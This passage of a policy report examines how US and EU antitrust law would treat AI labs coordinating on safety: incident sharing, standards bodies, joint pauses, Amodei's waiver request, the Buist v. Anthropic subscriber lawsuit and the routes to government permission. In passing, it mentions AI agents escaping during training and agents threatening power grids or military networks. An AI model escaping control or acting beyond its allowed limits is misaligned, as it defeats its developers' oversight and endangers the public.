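Reporting incidents to each other is nearly as safe if the labs describe only the fault and how to repair it. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But a report that an agent escaped during training may also reveal that a large run is under way, which helps a rival guess the release date. Felstead would like Congress to protect such exchanges expressly, while Miller thinks existing law already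 leaves considerable room for them. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said his staff discussed information-sharing and collaboration among AI companies "every single day", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

Courts usually judge common standards by the rule of reason, since a standard can help buyers compare products. Antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) disagree about how far to trust the companies that write standards. One thinks a standards body could address safety under current law, while another warns that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that keep competitors out.

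A dispute over electrical wiring supports the warning. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects wires, packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members who voted to keep plastic conduit out of a national code. The makers said plastic was dangerous in a fire. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against the largest of them. The labs' planned standards body would be easier to defend if smaller developers could help write its rules and any member could release a model that met those rules.

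Joint release conditions are harder to classify. An agreement to release models only after they pass certain tests resembles a safety standard if each lab can release as soon as its own model passes. It is more like a limit on output if one lab's failure delays the others, or if all the labs have to wait for an agreed date.

In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers, accusing them of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them, partly by agreeing on when they would all do so. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Delaying cleaner cars harmed public health, while AI labs would delay their models to protect people, but in both cases rivals promise not to get ahead of each other.

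A joint limit on capability growth carries the most legal risk because it works like a production quota. Amodei's speed limit comes closest to this. The thresholds Altman and Brockman proposed might be a little easier to defend, because a lab could pass each one by showing it had adequate safeguards. But the labs would still be agreeing on where everyone had to stop. One of the Chamber's experts thinks the rule of reason can deal with legitimate safety cooperation, but another doubts that the *Professional Engineers* decision lets a court weigh safety against lost competition.

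Felstead analyses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and notifies the other labs, which pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal risk if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, but much more if they all sign an agreement.

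In an intermediate version, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement. But one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's work, and courts sometimes infer an agreement among rivals from their separate deals with the same middleman.

He also points out that, in every version, the commitments, notices, inspections and penalties that make a pause more likely to hold also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. Ordinary cartels need the same measures, because their members are tempted to cheat too. A vague promise with no inspector is therefore the easiest kind of agreement to defend in court, but it gives a rival the least reason to slow down.

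### Amodei's request and the answers to it

OpenAI had already raised antitrust law with Congress when Amodei published his plan on 12 September 2026. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the labs "or at least enable" their discussions. Enabling the talks would not require officials to take part, but they would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". An antitrust waiver is official permission for competitors to make an agreement that competition law might otherwise forbid. Amodei's wording covers only the talks, so the labs might need further permission for any agreement to slow development.

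David Sacks, who by then chaired the president's council of science advisers, answered within a day. He told the companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence "is for you to agree not to ...". A company can safely follow this advice alone, but two companies that followed it literally, by agreeing with each other, would risk a lawsuit under section 1.

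Sacks thinks product liability and market pressure already restrain developers. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat standalone software as a product whose maker can be liable without being at fault. Such liability makes rushing more expensive for every lab without requiring the labs to agree on anything.

On 14 September Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but said OpenAI did not need to wait for them, or for an antitrust exemption, to start giving people confidence in its conduct. OpenAI can do much of that work alone, by letting in evaluators and writing safety cases. Altman and Amodei could both be right, because a lab can restrain itself without permission but may well need permission to agree on a joint limit.

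Amodei was unlikely to get his waiver from Congress either. At a Senate hearing shortly before, the Republican Josh Hawley had said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption, because they could collude and stifle competition. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about an exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which is much broader than a waiver for conversations.

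"Moat-digging" means building a barrier against competitors. Accusing leading developers of it fits a slowdown only partly, because challengers could catch up while the leaders slowed down. The accusation would fit much better if the leaders could also impose their rules on the challengers.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests on section 1 alone (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement, and they hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

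The plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They allege that Amodei proposed it in his essay, that Altman, Musk and Hassabis accepted it the same day, and that OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed it by disclosing the company's joint work with Anthropic and Google. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. If courts accepted that argument, companies would have a reason not to ask the government whether a plan was lawful.

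The plaintiffs object to private agreement among the labs, which they call a "shortcut" that replaces each company's responsibility for its own conduct. They accept that a lab may slow down on its own, and that the labs may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They do not claim that the companies' fears are fake.

Speaking openly is not enough to protect the companies. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive used a public call with investors to suggest ending a price war with its only rival. Rivals can also form an illegal agreement without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found that film distributors had conspired, without proof that they had spoken to each other. Each had received the same proposal, knew that the others had too, and carried it out.

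The subscribers' case is weaker on that last point. The distributors put the plan into effect, but when the subscribers sued, no lab had publicly accepted a joint limit on its models. Altman had promised to admit evaluators, which does not stop OpenAI from improving its products. Musk had posted that Amodei was right, but SpaceXAI was not among the three companies that Lehane said were working together. Private documents could change this assessment if the case gets far enough for the plaintiffs to demand them.

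The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. They say they pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would under full competition, which they call a "quality-adjusted overcharge". If a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less, each subscriber would lose $1 a month. Ten million subscribers would lose $120 million a year, which a court would triple to $360 million. But nobody can observe the models that the labs would have built without an agreement, so the 5% would be very hard to prove. The plaintiffs concede that no effect has reached the products yet, but argue that the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release.

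The companies had until mid-October to respond, and Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins is due to hold the first case conference on 23 December. In early December, there was no public sign that the court had ruled on the claim or allowed the plaintiffs to represent other subscribers. The case can discourage the labs from talking even if it fails, and the essays that Amodei, Altman and Brockman published on 30 November gave the plaintiffs more public statements to quote.

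### Why an American waiver would not be enough

The labs also sell their models in Europe, where American permission would not protect them. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and it lists limiting "technical development" as an example. It applies to companies based elsewhere if their agreement affects the European market. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, compared with a maximum of 3% under the AI Act for developers of general-purpose models.

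In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond the legal minimum, even though the three had not fixed prices. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The labs could argue that, unlike the carmakers, they would be restraining a danger rather than a benefit, but they would have to make that argument after signing their agreement and at their own risk.

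This is because the EU stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Until then, companies could show the Commission an agreement and ask it to confirm that the benefits justified the restriction. Companies now have to judge for themselves whether their agreement meets four conditions:

- it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers receive a fair share of the benefit;
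- every restriction is necessary;
- enough competition remains.

A pause might satisfy the second condition if it prevented a disaster, but the labs would find it hard to prove that a disaster would otherwise have happened. If all the leading developers joined, they would also have trouble showing that enough competition remained.

Constantin (2026) concludes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe cannot grant a waiver. The Commission has since created only one informal safe harbour for competitors' standards, which covers sustainability. But it can still give informal guidance on a new question, as it did in April 2020, when it sent a "comfort letter" to medicine manufacturers that wanted to coordinate supplies for Covid patients. Such a letter does not bind a court. When Amodei asked the US government for help in September, nobody had yet asked the Commission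 for help.

### Ways to obtain permission

Felstead wants a narrow protection for safety work, not a general exemption, because legal uncertainty can stop labs from cooperating even where the law allows it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a "ruse" and favor structured safety talks instead. Most of the experts the Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption, but many would welcome government guidance. The Chamber published their answers without names or a count, so the answers give only a rough idea of opinion in the field. One expert preferred regulating developers directly because the developers' own incentives had not protected the public.

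Critics have good reason to worry about what rivals might discuss if allowed to meet. People who know their labs' release plans could move from discussing safety tests to discussing prices, or rules that would keep a challenger such as Cohere out of the market. A waiver could reduce this danger if it listed the permitted subjects, required an official to attend and expired after a fixed period. The table compares the main American options.

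| Remedy | Who has to act | Could it cover a joint limit on capability? | Protection against private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law that sets the limit | Congress | Yes | Strong for conduct the law requires |
| An antitrust exemption | Congress | Yes, if Congress says so | Strong within its terms |
| A business review letter | The Justice Department | Only as a statement of the department's own intentions | None |
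| The law on research ventures | The labs, by notifying the agencies | No | Single instead of triple damages |
| The law on standards bodies | The standards body, by notifying the agencies | No | Single damages for the body, nothing for its members |
| A government-supervised agreement | The president and the attorney general | Possibly | A legal defence |

According to Felstead, the cleanest remedy is a law that sets the limit, though it is also the least likely in the near future. Companies that obey a statute are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear. The SAFE AI Act would work this way by allowing a regulator to limit how fast capabilities grow.

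A business review letter would be much quicker. A company describes its plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2020 the department promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days. But a letter would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing, and the department can later change its position. One of the Chamber's experts thought the procedure was well suited to AI safety but wished for more confidence in the current antitrust agencies.

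The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024, and in 2026 they opened an inquiry into what should replace them. Felstead writes that several submissions to the inquiry asked for protection for AI safety work. He wants new guidelines to explain when a court should judge a pause by the rule of reason.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some kinds of joint work. Courts must judge a qualifying research venture by the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the antitrust agencies is liable only for actual damages, not triple. The Act could help labs that wanted to develop tests together, but it excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress could amend it to allow temporary limits, subject to outside review, that are tied to a specific danger such as a newly discovered vulnerability.

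Congress extended similar protection to standards bodies in 2004, though not to the companies that belong to them. A body qualifies only if its procedures are open and balance the interests of those affected, so the three founders of the planned Standards Authority could not write the rules among themselves. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. It might cover some reports of escaped agents, but Congress let it lapse for six weeks in late 2025, so labs would need a more dependable exemption for a lasting arrangement.

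American law already allows something close to the supervised talks that Amodei asked for. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors to meet a threat to national defence. The attorney general has to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose, and an official chairs the meetings. Companies that keep to the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Officials could try to apply it to AI agents that threaten power grids or military networks, but only an administration that wanted a slowdown would sponsor an agreement to slow down.

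Informal approval from the White House would not protect the labs. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices said that federal officials had known about their scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. The six companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If they also agreed at those meetings to slow down, President Trump's signature would not protect them.
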